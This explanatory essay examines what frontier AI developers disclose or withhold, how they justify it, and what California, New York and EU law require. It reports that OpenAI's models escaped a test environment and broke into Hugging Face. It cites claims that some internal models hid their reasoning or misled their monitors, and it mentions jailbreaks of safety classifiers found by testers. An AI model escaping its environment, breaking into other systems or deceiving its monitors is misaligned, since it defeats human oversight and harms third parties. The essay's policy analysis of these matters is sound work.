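# Transparency and Secrecy at Frontier AI Companies: What They Disclose, What They Withhold, and Whether Their Public-Interest Commitments Constrain Them

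## What AI companies promised to share and what they now keep back

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. The five usually listed are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude), Google DeepMind (formed by merging Google Brain and DeepMind), Meta (which owns Facebook) and xAI (founded by Elon Musk). These companies train the models, run most of the tests on them and keep the records of what happens when people use them. Outsiders have to rely on what the companies publish, what the law requires them to hand over, and what testers, employees and journalists reveal.

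Three of the five companies say their purpose is to serve everyone. Google DeepMind's mission is "to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity". OpenAI declares that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". Anthropic's incorporation papers commit it "to responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) compares these statements and the legal forms behind them. Google is a traditional for-profit corporation. OpenAI began as a nonprofit and is now a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of those the company affects. Anthropic is also a PBC, and a trust elects some of its directors.

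A company that works for its shareholders owes the public little explanation beyond what the law requires, but one that claims to work for humanity has named the public as its beneficiary and still asks it to trust decisions whose grounds it cannot see. Lévesque concludes that all of these companies, whatever their structure, choose money when it conflicts with their mission. Secrecy alone would not prove her right, since some information could help someone cause harm, and a company acting for the public would withhold that too. It is hard for outsiders to tell whether a company is keeping a secret for the public's sake or its own.

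Outsiders rely on compulsory filings even to track changes in the companies' mission statements. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's latest yearly filing with the US tax authority leaves out the word "safely", which had appeared in the mission statement in earlier filings. Alnoor Ebrahim, a scholar of nonprofit accountability, noticed the change in the forms. The new wording nearly matches a sentence that has been on OpenAI's website since 2018, so the change may mean less than it seems. Anthropic is not a nonprofit and files no such form. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) read its incorporation papers instead and found that the 2021 version referred to the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", while later versions refer to humanity's long-term benefit.

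### Five kinds of information and who receives them

A frontier developer has five kinds of information about its models and itself. Some audiences may learn a fact years after others, or never.

| Kind of information | What it includes | Who may receive it |
|---|---|---|
| How the company built the model | Training data, computing power, architecture | A limited circle of staff; sometimes selected third parties; seldom the public |
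| What the model can do | Exam and benchmark scores, tests of dangerous skills | Staff and outside evaluators before release; the public at release |
| How the company tested and safeguarded it | Test methods, safeguards, known weaknesses | Outside evaluators in some detail; the public in summary |
| What went wrong | Break-ins, misuse, failed safeguards | Staff first; then regulators, outside investigators and the public, in varying order |
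| Who decides | Who can stop a release, who elects the board | The public in outline; investors and regulators in more detail |

Companies guard the first kind most closely because a rival could use it directly. Much of it qualifies as a trade secret, which is commercially valuable information that the law protects as long as its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Publishing the information ends that protection, so companies have a reason to withhold even details that would do no harm if disclosed.

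The public learns about a model's capabilities and tests mainly from its system card (the older name is "model card"), which the developer publishes and which also describes the model's risks and safeguards. In a second document, the safety framework, the developer sets out which capabilities count as dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. Readers look in the system card for evidence that a given model is above or below those thresholds.

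Researchers at AI companies also study their rivals' system cards to learn how others handle practical problems such as monitoring a model, as Cotra (2026) explains in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Sharing such detail privately with a competitor is hard, socially and legally, so they rely mainly on what is published. Ajeya Cotra, who worked on an investigation by METR, an outside evaluator (an organisation other than the developer that tests models or examines safety practices), finds that system cards seldom contain enough detail for this purpose. Her complaint carries some weight, because if people who know the field and work with similar systems cannot reconstruct what a rival did, an outside scientist has little chance of doing so.

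METR's investigation concerned the fourth kind of information. In 2026 OpenAI acknowledged that its own models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR's published report included an appendix on its methods but not the prompts or code it had used. Cotra thinks a careful reader can interpret the findings about as well as she can. That is a high standard for an incident report, and meeting it required outside investigators with access to the company's evidence.

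The companies publish the names and powers of the groups involved in release decisions. OpenAI (2025) described a Safety Advisory Group of staff that makes recommendations to the leadership, and a board committee, the Safety and Security Committee, that has authority to delay a release. Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* describes an internal Responsibility and Safety Council that reviews research and projects and is co-chaired by the chief operating officer. These descriptions show who could object to a release, but not whether anyone has objected or what happened next.

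A regulator may learn facts about a company months before the public does. Before it sold shares to the public, Anthropic confidentially sent a draft of its registration statement to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US regulator of financial markets. Investors and everyone else could read a version only later. Lévesque cites an amended filing of November 2026, in which Anthropic disclosed an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion for the first nine months of the year. A law written to protect investors can therefore lead a company to disclose facts that it had not disclosed under its public-interest commitments.

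Staff know the most, and the gap between them and outsiders is widest for internal deployment, a company's use of its own model before or without public release. Companies normally publish a system card when they release a model, so a model kept internal may have none. In November 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources who believed that the gap between AI's power and human control over it was widening fast. According to the summary in IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, some internal models had hidden how they reached their answers or had given misleading explanations to the people monitoring them. The sources are anonymous and outsiders cannot check the tests they describe, but neither company denied the claims in the replies IBTimes UK reported. OpenAI pointed to new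 safety requirements that could slow releases, and an Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

### From the 2015 announcement to the GPT-4 report

OpenAI's publications give the clearest record of how the field moved away from openness. These historical documents show what the company promised and when it changed its reasons, but they are not a guide to its current policy.

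On 11 December 2015, OpenAI introduced itself as a nonprofit research company that would build value "for everyone rather than shareholders" (OpenAI, 2015). It made a firm commitment to share any patents with the world. Its researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish their work", but it set no rule about what its managers might hold back. People often remember the announcement as a promise to publish everything. Ebrahim, in an article for The Fletcher School, also goes somewhat further than the announcement did, describing OpenAI's original purpose as making its findings public and royalty-free.

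By 2018 the company was already preparing its readers for less. In its Charter, a statement of the principles by which it meant to pursue its mission, OpenAI noted that it then published most of its AI research, and added that it expected "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". The same sentence has a second half, which people quote less: the importance of sharing "safety, policy, and standards research" would grow. So the Charter offered a kind of exchange, with less about how to build powerful systems and more about how to make them safe. Commercial competition does not appear in this passage as a reason for withholding anything. (OpenAI issued a newer statement of principles in 2026, according to index.vn, so the Charter is no longer its latest word.)

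OpenAI first used the passage in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) quoted the Charter and said that OpenAI would withhold the full model, the dataset and the training code, because people might use the model to produce misleading news, impersonate others or automate spam. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and admitted that it was not sure the decision was right. The post still disclosed that the model had 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a network learns in training, and that OpenAI had trained it on the text of 8 million web pages, found by following links that Reddit users had rated well. Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, who later helped found Anthropic, were among those who wrote the post.

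OpenAI then began a staged release, publishing the GPT-2 models from smallest to largest and watching for effects after each step. In May 2019 it released a version with 345 million parameters and gave the two larger ones only to partners who studied security and misuse. By the time it released the full model in November, its partners had some results. Readers in a survey gave the largest model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the next size down, so the last step added little credibility. Researchers on extremism had shown that they could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but conceded that it could not be aware of every threat.

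This outcome could mean that the original fear was overblown or that a careful release worked as it should. The evidence cannot settle which, because nobody tried an immediate full release. In either case, OpenAI stated a danger, gave partners access, published findings and then changed its decision in the open, so critics could follow each step.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (March 2023) covers the model's abilities and risks at length but discloses almost nothing about how OpenAI built it. The report gives scores on dozens of school and professional exams, including a simulated bar exam on which GPT-4 scored around the top 10% of test takers. It also includes a long system card on the model's risks and on the work of experts who attacked the model to find its weaknesses. The report describes GPT-4 only as a Transformer (the standard design for language models), trained on public and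 licensed data and then tuned with human feedback. OpenAI withheld the model's size, hardware, computing power, dataset construction and training method, citing "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models.

One chart shows how carefully OpenAI avoided disclosing the computing power used to train GPT-4. The company had used much smaller models, some trained with ten thousand times less computing power, to predict GPT-4's final error rate at guessing text, and the chart shows how accurate the prediction was. But the chart gives computing power only relative to GPT-4, which is set at 1, so readers cannot work out the actual amount.

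Outsiders had to guess at the model's size. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023) used the chart to estimate very roughly 17 trillion parameters. By the same reasoning, training would have needed about 28 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, when the largest reported dataset held 1.4 trillion. The estimate depends on the assumption that errors in predicting code and ordinary language are comparable, and the improbable amount of data suggests that a step in the reasoning was wrong.

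Competition was the new element in OpenAI's reasons, and the report does not make clear how much of the silence it explains. The company's financial position had changed since the Charter. It had set up a for-profit subsidiary in 2019, in which Microsoft first invested $1 billion and, by 2024, more than $13 billion in total. In an interview dated a month after the report, Stanford eCorner's *Open-Source vs. Closed-Source AI* (2023), Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-author of the 2015 announcement, was asked whether safety or business had driven the closing of the models. He answered that capability was "still not that high" and that the field was for now "in the competitive phase"; safety would become the obvious reason later, as models grew stronger. This was a spoken answer, and it does not show that OpenAI had no safety concerns about GPT-4, but it makes it hard to treat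 the report's two reasons as equally important.

OpenAI also said in the report that it would give further technical details to third parties, who would advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness. This meant that people chosen by the company, rather than the public, would judge how open it should be.

### Transparency is not the same as open weights

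Sutskever's interviewer asked about open source, and arguments about secrecy often shift to that question. A model's weights are the numbers it has learned, in effect the model itself. A company that publishes them lets anyone with suitable computers run the model, alter it and try to remove its safeguards, and it cannot recall the copies. Transparency instead concerns what the company tells others about the model, the tests, the incidents and its own decisions.

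Releasing a model's weights and disclosing information about the model are separate decisions. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld GPT-2's weights but still described its size and data. A company could also publish its weights and say nothing about the training data, the safety tests or who approved the release. Sutskever argued that open models keep power from collecting in a few companies, but that it would be irresponsible to give away a sufficiently capable system, such as one that could set up and run a biological laboratory on its own. Both arguments are about releasing the model itself. The second justifies withholding the weights, but a company would need a further argument to justify keeping quiet about a failed test.

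### Since GPT-4

Disclosure has been uneven since 2023. Transformer's *We need to know what’s happening with AI* recorded two lapses from 2025: Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing its safety results, and OpenAI issued no system card for GPT-4.1. Both companies had voluntarily promised the White House that they would publish reports on significant new models. The commitment set no deadline, so Google's delay may not have broken its terms, but for those weeks nobody outside the company could tell whether it had tested the model for dangerous capabilities.

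In November 2026 OpenAI became somewhat more open. Jakub Pachocki, Sutskever's successor as chief scientist, published the company's internal record of perplexity in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text before it receives its later training. Laboratories usually treat such figures as closely guarded trade secrets, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. The scores (lower is better) run from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 through 0.91 for GPT-4 to about 0.76 for a recent model. Pachocki conceded that they would help competitors see where OpenAI stood, but published them because he judged the need for shared safety measures across the industry more urgent. The GPT-4 report had given both competition and safety as reasons to withhold information.

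Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thanked the company for making a real sacrifice. The disclosure is still narrow. It supports OpenAI's own proposal for an industry-wide limit on development, and OpenAI released the scores without disclosing the data, architecture or computing power behind them. OpenAI measured them on a snapshot of its own code, so outsiders cannot repeat the measurement, and no other laboratory's figures were available for comparison.

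## Deciding what to publish, what to show privately and what to withhold

Neither competition nor safety justifies withholding everything that OpenAI withheld about GPT-4. Anyone deciding what a developer should disclose needs to consider such reasons separately, because each applies only to particular information and particular readers. For example, a good reason to keep a document off the internet may not justify withholding it from a regulator.

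### Reasons to keep information back

An information hazard is true information whose spread could help someone cause harm. At an AI company it might be a transcript in which a model explains how to make a virus spread more easily. Whether publishing such information does harm overall depends on who would read it and what they could already do. After the dispute over GPT-2, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) worked out when publication does more harm than good in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*.

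Attackers gain from a publication only if they can use the knowledge and would not have obtained it anyway. Publication therefore most helps moderately skilled attackers, who can apply a finding but could not make it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of skill the "Goldilocks zone", and where it falls depends on what researchers release. An original idea mainly helps strong groups that had come close to finding it, code helps weaker ones, and a trained model helps people who could not afford to train one. Defenders gain only if they learn something new from the publication, a defence exists, and adopting it is not too burdensome.

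Publishing a software flaw usually helps defenders, because programmers can often write a repair within weeks and distribute it automatically. Security researchers therefore tend to publish flaws after warning the software's maker. Flaws in locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher showed how to derive a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the whole lock system in each building. Shevlane and Dafoe think AI misuse is often similarly hard to fix, because AI can imitate people. Criminals had already used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone, and no software update can stop people from trusting a familiar voice. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research with potential for misuse will reduce security in a significant share of cases.

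They were writing about research and counted only the effects on misuse, not benefits such as the chance to hold laboratories to account. Their reasoning gives little support to a company that stays silent about a failed test when it could describe the failure without describing a method of attack. It also rules out a common excuse for publishing, that someone else soon will. Researchers should instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to make.

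Describing the company's defences could also help a state or a rival steal a model's weights. In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, METR argues that companies should be more open about unreleased models, but accepts that transparency sometimes conflicts with security. The conflict is real for details of access controls and monitoring systems, but weaker for a statement that an outside team inspected the defences and found them adequate or poor.

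Economists have long made a commercial case for secrecy, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom summarised in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017): a firm that cannot profit from its ideas has less reason to pay for research. He also gave reasons to doubt that openness would end such research. The firm that has an idea first keeps a head start while others copy it, and talented researchers prefer employers who let them publish. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) adds that a developer loses little by publishing what its competitors already know. The developer can also give more sensitive commercial information to a government at little risk, if the government keeps it secure.

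Bostrom's main concern was a race to build superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people. When every developer has the same algorithms, they differ only in computing power and data, so more of them are close to the lead. Suppose the leader's system is complete except for six more months of safety work. If its lead is shorter than that, a less careful competitor may finish first. A safety measure that makes the system slower carries the same risk.

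This argument supports secrecy only at a company that would use its lead to slow down. A developer that relies on this argument should therefore say in advance what findings would make it pause. Secrecy is also risky because a long lead could let a small group keep the benefits of advanced AI for itself. In *Clopen AI*, an early response to Bostrom's paper, Krakovna (2016) noted that many people feared such a concentration of power.

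Bostrom's view of openness depended on what was being shared. He thought sharing safety techniques was "unambiguously good" as long as it revealed little else, and he generally welcomed openness about a developer's goals and governance. He saw openness about capabilities as mixed, because it would help society prepare but might intensify the race. For science and source code, he thought the timing mattered, since a developer could publish early, while the drawbacks were small, and stop later. OpenAI took roughly this course. But Bostrom pointed out that a developer that remains free to stop publishing cannot use its present openness as a credible promise to share later.

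Some tests also lose their value when people can read them. If the questions and answers reach the web, they may enter the training data of a later model, which then scores well because it has seen them. A developer could also deliberately train a model to pass. Detection systems have a similar weakness, as experiments with Grover, a model that writes fake news articles, showed. When researchers removed the articles that their detector caught, it was worse at spotting the remaining ones until it had trained on many of them.

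This is a good reason to withhold test questions, answer keys and the exact settings of a monitor, but not the number of questions, the skill they measure or the score. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests after consulting 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. They want developers to tell the public what a test measures, how they ran it and how the result affected their decisions, and they supply a three-page template for doing so.

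### Reasons to disclose

Developers get constant feedback on whether a model works and much less on whether it is safe. Bostrom inferred that developers can fool themselves more easily about safety than about capability, and that outside checks are therefore especially useful for safety. He gave no examples, but *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) cites several. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents and found several new weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI also gave British and American government testers non-public versions of their classifiers, the programs that detect forbidden requests. The testers found ways around them, including "universal jailbreaks", which are prompts that defeat a safeguard across many kinds of request. The companies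 used the findings to strengthen their safeguards.

These successes came from private access, so they are better evidence for outside scrutiny than for publication. Publication helps with a different kind of error, badly designed tests, which outsiders can often recognise from a good description. Transformer quotes an independent analyst who studied the biological tests of OpenAI's o1-preview model and could not tell whether the model met the company's own definition of high risk. The analyst doubted that OpenAI could tell either. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), which compared three reports from that spring with the STREAM standard, similarly argues that more detail would let more kinds of expert suggest improvements.

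Disclosure can also give people time to prepare. The publication Transformer argues that if a company learns that its model can explain new routes to a biological weapon, biosecurity experts and officials need to know immediately. Peter Wildeford, co-founder of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told it that the public should also hear soon after the discovery. The value of a warning again depends on whether a defence exists. Shevlane and Dafoe doubt the value of simply warning society about machine-written text if people can do little except distrust everything they read. But a warning seldom needs to include the dangerous method. For example, knowing the size of a nuclear explosion helps people to protect themselves, but a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge would not.

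Written disclosures let outsiders compare a company's conduct with its promises, but a company's report on itself is still only a claim. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) conclude that public disclosure alone cannot justify trust in frontier developers, because much of the important detail is properly confidential and takes experts to interpret. They propose letting independent auditors examine the evidence in private, some of it on the company's premises and under strict confidentiality agreements. The public would then get a summary or a redacted report, while the board, the executives and sometimes a regulator would get the full text. Companies already share confidential records with financial auditors and potential buyers on similar terms.

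Graded disclosure, in which developers show some material only to selected people, is the main advance on the earlier debate. Bostrom wrote when most leading developers published regularly, and he mainly compared publishing with secrecy, although he noted that some developers might choose their audience. Shevlane and Dafoe mentioned circulating some tools only among scientists but did not develop the idea. Graded disclosure addresses much of the worry about misuse, because a vetted evaluator can check a dangerous finding without spreading it. The debate about model weights has moved the same way. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of release that depend on a risk assessment, instead of a choice between open and closed.

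Graded disclosure does less to reduce racing between companies, because rivals respond to what they learn about each other. Bostrom hoped that openness about goals would build trust, and that developers who expected to share in a competitor's success would feel less pressure to cut corners on safety. Charnock and colleagues add that a company may improve its practices when a competitor shows better ones. But they also expect that a company could use a rival's weak controls to excuse its own, or might feel compelled to move computing power into automated research if it saw a rival doing so. Disclosure can help rivals coordinate, but a capability figure may do little to help them unless it comes with a proposal for restraint.

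### When the safety reason and the commercial reason coincide

Kahn (2023) reports in *With GPT-4, OpenAI’s chief scientist says the company has ‘a recipe for producing magic’* that even in the week of GPT-4's release, Sutskever gave competition as the main reason for withholding details about the model. Kahn lists the number of chips and the model's carbon footprint among the withheld items. The carbon footprint would not help anyone build a weapon, but a rival might use it to estimate how much computing power was used.

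A useful test of a company's reason for withholding something is whether it would still do so if no rival could use the information. OpenAI would almost certainly not withhold GPT-4's chip count in that case, but it would still withhold instructions for altering a pathogen.

OpenAI's o1 model is a harder case. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) introduced it as a model that reasons at length in text before it answers. OpenAI decided to show users a summary of that text instead of the original, citing user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the reasoning. Monitoring is a safety reason, because the text is most informative when the company has not trained the model to make it presentable, and such text may be unfit for users. But OpenAI could let people read the reasoning without training the model on their reactions. The answer to the test can therefore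 depend on the audience. If rivals could not learn from the text, OpenAI might still hide it from ordinary users, but it would have little reason to refuse vetted researchers.

The test does not detect embarrassment, which may lead a company to hide a failed safeguard from everyone, not just its rivals. Outsiders therefore need to ask a second question: who could do harm with this information, and how? If the company can name nobody, it is probably protecting its reputation. The test will also wrongly fail a company that gives the racing argument in good faith, because that argument is a safety reason that depends entirely on what rivals would do. Outsiders have to judge such a company by its commitments to slow down.

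Outsiders cannot observe what a company would disclose if it had no rivals, but they can check whether it withholds information that competitors already have and whether it shows the information to a regulator in confidence. Publishing a measure when the results are good and stopping when they are bad also suggests that competition is not the main reason for withholding it. A company is entitled to protect what it paid to develop, but it should say that its reason is commercial. Such a reason seldom justifies withholding information from a regulator that can keep it confidential.

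### Disclosing how a company uses its own models

Charnock and colleagues apply graded disclosure to developers' internal use of their models, where outsiders know least. They cover any model that does privileged work inside a developer, such as AI research, producing training data, testing other models or maintaining core systems. They include models that customers can also use, so their definition is wider than the usual one of internal deployment. They divide the information into four categories.

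**Capabilities.** A developer would say how its internal models relate to its public ones, how they score on a few tests of research and software engineering, and how much of its computing power for running models goes to them. Outsiders could then follow the pace of progress inside the company and notice a sudden jump. Publishing these facts could also reveal the company's research strategy, give away a new training run long before release or push rivals to speed up. Charnock and colleagues would tell auditors and regulators how the models relate, then tell the public after a short delay. The developer could publish computing figures as relative numbers, or keep them in confidential reports if even relative numbers might encourage a race. Charnock and colleagues point out that Anthropic has already published one sensitive figure, an average fourfold gain in productivity among staff who used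 its Mythos Preview model.

**Usage information** covers the tasks that models perform, how long they run without human direction, and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. These facts indicate how far an accident could spread before anyone noticed. Publishing them might also expose the company's working methods to competitors, or draw criticism if people have little control over the models. The proposal is to publish a general summary and give the details to trusted outsiders. OpenAI has already said that its researchers used Codex, its coding system, to monitor and debug the training of Codex releases.

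Disclosing safety mitigations would show whether a company has protections and has seriously tried to break them, but it could also help attackers find weaknesses. Charnock and colleagues distinguish alignment practices, which shape how a model behaves, from safeguards, which catch violations by users or by the model. A company can usually publish its alignment practices without revealing a specific weakness. It should share detailed descriptions of its safeguards through secure channels and give the public a general or redacted account.

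If a company published its governance practices, outsiders would learn which uses it forbids, who has access to its models, how staff report problems and how often it reviews its rules. They could then judge whether it has thought about the main dangers. Anthropic, for example, disclosed that it set aside 24 hours for alignment tests before wide internal use of Mythos Preview. But a company that has to publish such things may avoid examining itself closely for fear of what it would have to report, so the paper accepts that outside reviewers may keep their findings confidential.

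A confidential review may help a company correct weak governance, but it also spares the company the public judgment that weak governance deserves. Under the second question above, embarrassment alone does not justify withholding the review's general conclusion, even if the reviewers' notes stay private.

Charnock and colleagues list four priorities for a company unwilling to answer everything: what worrying behaviour it monitors and how it would respond, how its internal models' abilities differ from those of its public models, what safeguards it uses, and how much of the change to its training process is reviewed by human experts. They add in an appendix that the last of these may belong in private reports. They propose that companies report every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change. Regular reports can include uses unconnected with any release, which a system card would miss.

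They are less convincing on whether developers will report honestly. They concede that outsiders can hardly verify such reports, but argue that developers have only weak incentives to mislead because published safety frameworks leave a record that others can use against them later. Yet they themselves list several reasons a company might fear disclosing the truth, including reputational damage and regulatory attention, and a record exposes a false statement only if someone obtains the facts. Direct access is the better safeguard. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR examine their most capable internal models for an assessment it published in May 2026.

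### Five items sorted

No law requires the allocation below. It is a judgment that follows from the arguments above.

| Information | Public | Regulator and vetted evaluator | Nobody outside | When | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological-risk test result | Score, skill tested, comparison with human experts, company's conclusion | Regulator: full result and reasoning. Evaluator: questions, answers, scoring | Hazardous details that nobody needs to check the test | Regulator at once if the result is alarming; public by release at the latest | The score warns people; the answers could help an attacker and would spoil the test |
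| Parameter count | Exact figure, after a delay | Exact figure on request | Nothing | Public about a year after release | Almost wholly commercial |
| Safeguard's failure rate | Rate, kinds of attack, effort the testers needed | Regulator: rate and repair plan. Evaluator: working attacks | Passwords and similar security secrets | Regulator and evaluator at once; public after repair or by a fixed deadline | Users need to know the risk; attackers could copy the method |
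| Extent of internal model use | Kinds of task; whether models run alone for minutes, hours or days | Share of computing power; share of training changes that experts review | Code and working methods with no bearing on oversight | Every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change | Shows the scale of a possible accident; exact figures could speed up rivals |
| Board decision to delay a release | The delay, the type of risk, what changed before release | Evidence, minutes, any dissent | Confidential legal advice | Regulator within days; public when the delay ends or by a fixed deadline | Shows whether the board uses its power |

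The biological score is safe to publish mainly because an attacker can learn little from it about how to carry out an attack. That changes if the company has also released the model's weights, because attackers can then use the score to identify a capable model that they can run without the company's safeguards. Withholding the score would be a poor remedy, since attackers could test the model themselves. The company should have run the test before it released the weights.

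The public loses little by waiting for the parameter count, because size alone does not show what a model can do or how well the company controls it. The one-year delay is arbitrary, and a company whose rivals already know the figure has no reason to wait.

A failure rate means little without the conditions of the test. One successful attack in a hundred is a bad result if amateurs managed it in an afternoon, but a fairly good one if specialists needed weeks. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommends warning those who can fix a specific weakness before disclosing it more widely. Some weaknesses can't be fixed, so there also needs to be a deadline for telling the public. When it passes, the company can publish the failure rate while keeping the working attack private.

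The board's decision is the hardest of the five to classify. If the company announced it immediately, rivals and thieves might learn that it has an unusually capable model, and directors might hesitate to order a delay that they would have to explain the next day. But if the company never discloses such decisions, outsiders cannot tell whether the board uses its power, has never needed to, or has never dared to.

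Strauss and O'Reilly (2025), in *AI Isn’t a Superintelligence. It's a Market in Need of Disclosure*, would base disclosure on what matters to investors. They want companies to promptly file public reports of AI incidents that affect their operations, customers or earnings, and they dismiss the special legal forms of OpenAI and Anthropic as "accountability shields". An advantage of their rule is that courts and boards already understand it. It would probably reveal a delayed release that cost a company a great deal of money, but it could miss the delay of an unannounced model, however dangerous. A developer that claims to serve the public would therefore also have to report delays of dangerous models, even when those delays do not matter to investors.

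## Finding out what the law requires a company to disclose

The law requires much less disclosure than the arguments above would justify, but unlike most company promises, it carries penalties. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting at frontier developers. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares these state laws. Congress has not passed a federal law. The European Union has its own rules.

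### California's SB 53

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It was the first state law specifically on the safety of frontier models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The act applies to any company that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Such a company is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Most of the duties below apply only to large developers.

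Outsiders can usually find out whether a company passes the revenue threshold. The computing threshold is harder to check because companies usually keep that figure secret, so a smaller company could be covered without outsiders knowing. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) states in its opening findings that smaller companies' models might also become dangerous and require a further law.

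California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company sets its danger thresholds, uses outside evaluators, protects unreleased weights from theft and manages the risks of using its models internally. The company must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification for the change.

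The second public document is a transparency report, which a developer must publish by the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Every frontier developer must include basic facts such as the release date, the intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part and the other steps it took to follow its framework. A system card can serve as the report. Google published its safety results for Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after releasing the model. That delay would now be unlawful in California if the model was above the computing threshold.

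The act defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly, as the risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage, for example through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. A company can comply without disclosing anything about smaller harms. The act also doesn't specify how long or detailed the summaries must be.

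Some information goes only to the state. Every three months, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models. It may choose another "reasonable schedule" if it notifies the office in writing. Charnock and colleagues point out that the act does not specify what information about internal use the company must disclose.

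Developers must also report a critical safety incident to the office within 15 days of discovering it. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Four kinds of event qualify:

- access to a model's weights, or theft of them, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
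- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

OpenAI's models physically injured no one when they broke into Hugging Face, so the company probably had to report the attack only if it fitted the last description, and lawyers could disagree about whether it did. In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to extend the law. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company wanted developers to be required to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information.

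California's public records law does not give citizens access to these incident reports or to the summaries about internal use. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised, combined information about the incidents each year.

Only the Attorney General can enforce the act, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic takes in $1 million about every twelve minutes, at the revenue rate it disclosed for the first nine months of 2026. Companies may be more deterred by the publicity that would follow if the state found they had lied about their safety work or broken their own frameworks.

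Since January 2026, a California statute older than SB 53 has required developers to post documentation about the data used to train generative AI systems they offer to Californians. The California Legislature's *SB 53* summarises that statute at the beginning but does not itself deal with training data.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Legislators amended it in 2026 to follow California's model, with the same computing and revenue thresholds and duty to publish a framework. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, a much shorter deadline than California's. Reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers. Developers face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

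Illinois's SB 315 will require annual independent audits from 2028. California requires a large developer only to describe its approach to outside evaluators and the extent of their involvement, so a company that used none could apparently comply by saying so.

The EU AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based and whatever its revenue. A developer must adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content it used for training. It must also prepare technical documentation, including the number of parameters, and show it on request to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Their developers must test them, reduce the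 risks, secure them and report serious incidents "without undue delay".

A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out a way to meet these duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole Code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. A company that does not sign must still obey the Act and show by other means that it does.

Signatories must give the AI Office a safety framework and, by the time they release a model, a report on its risks. The report must describe how the company has used the model and expects to use it, including to develop or test other models. Charnock and colleagues find this requirement as unspecific as California's. The Code is more specific about incidents. After learning that its model may be involved, a company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity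 breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. An attack like the one on Hugging Face would be much easier to classify under the Code than under SB 53, because a cybersecurity breach can qualify even if nobody is hurt.

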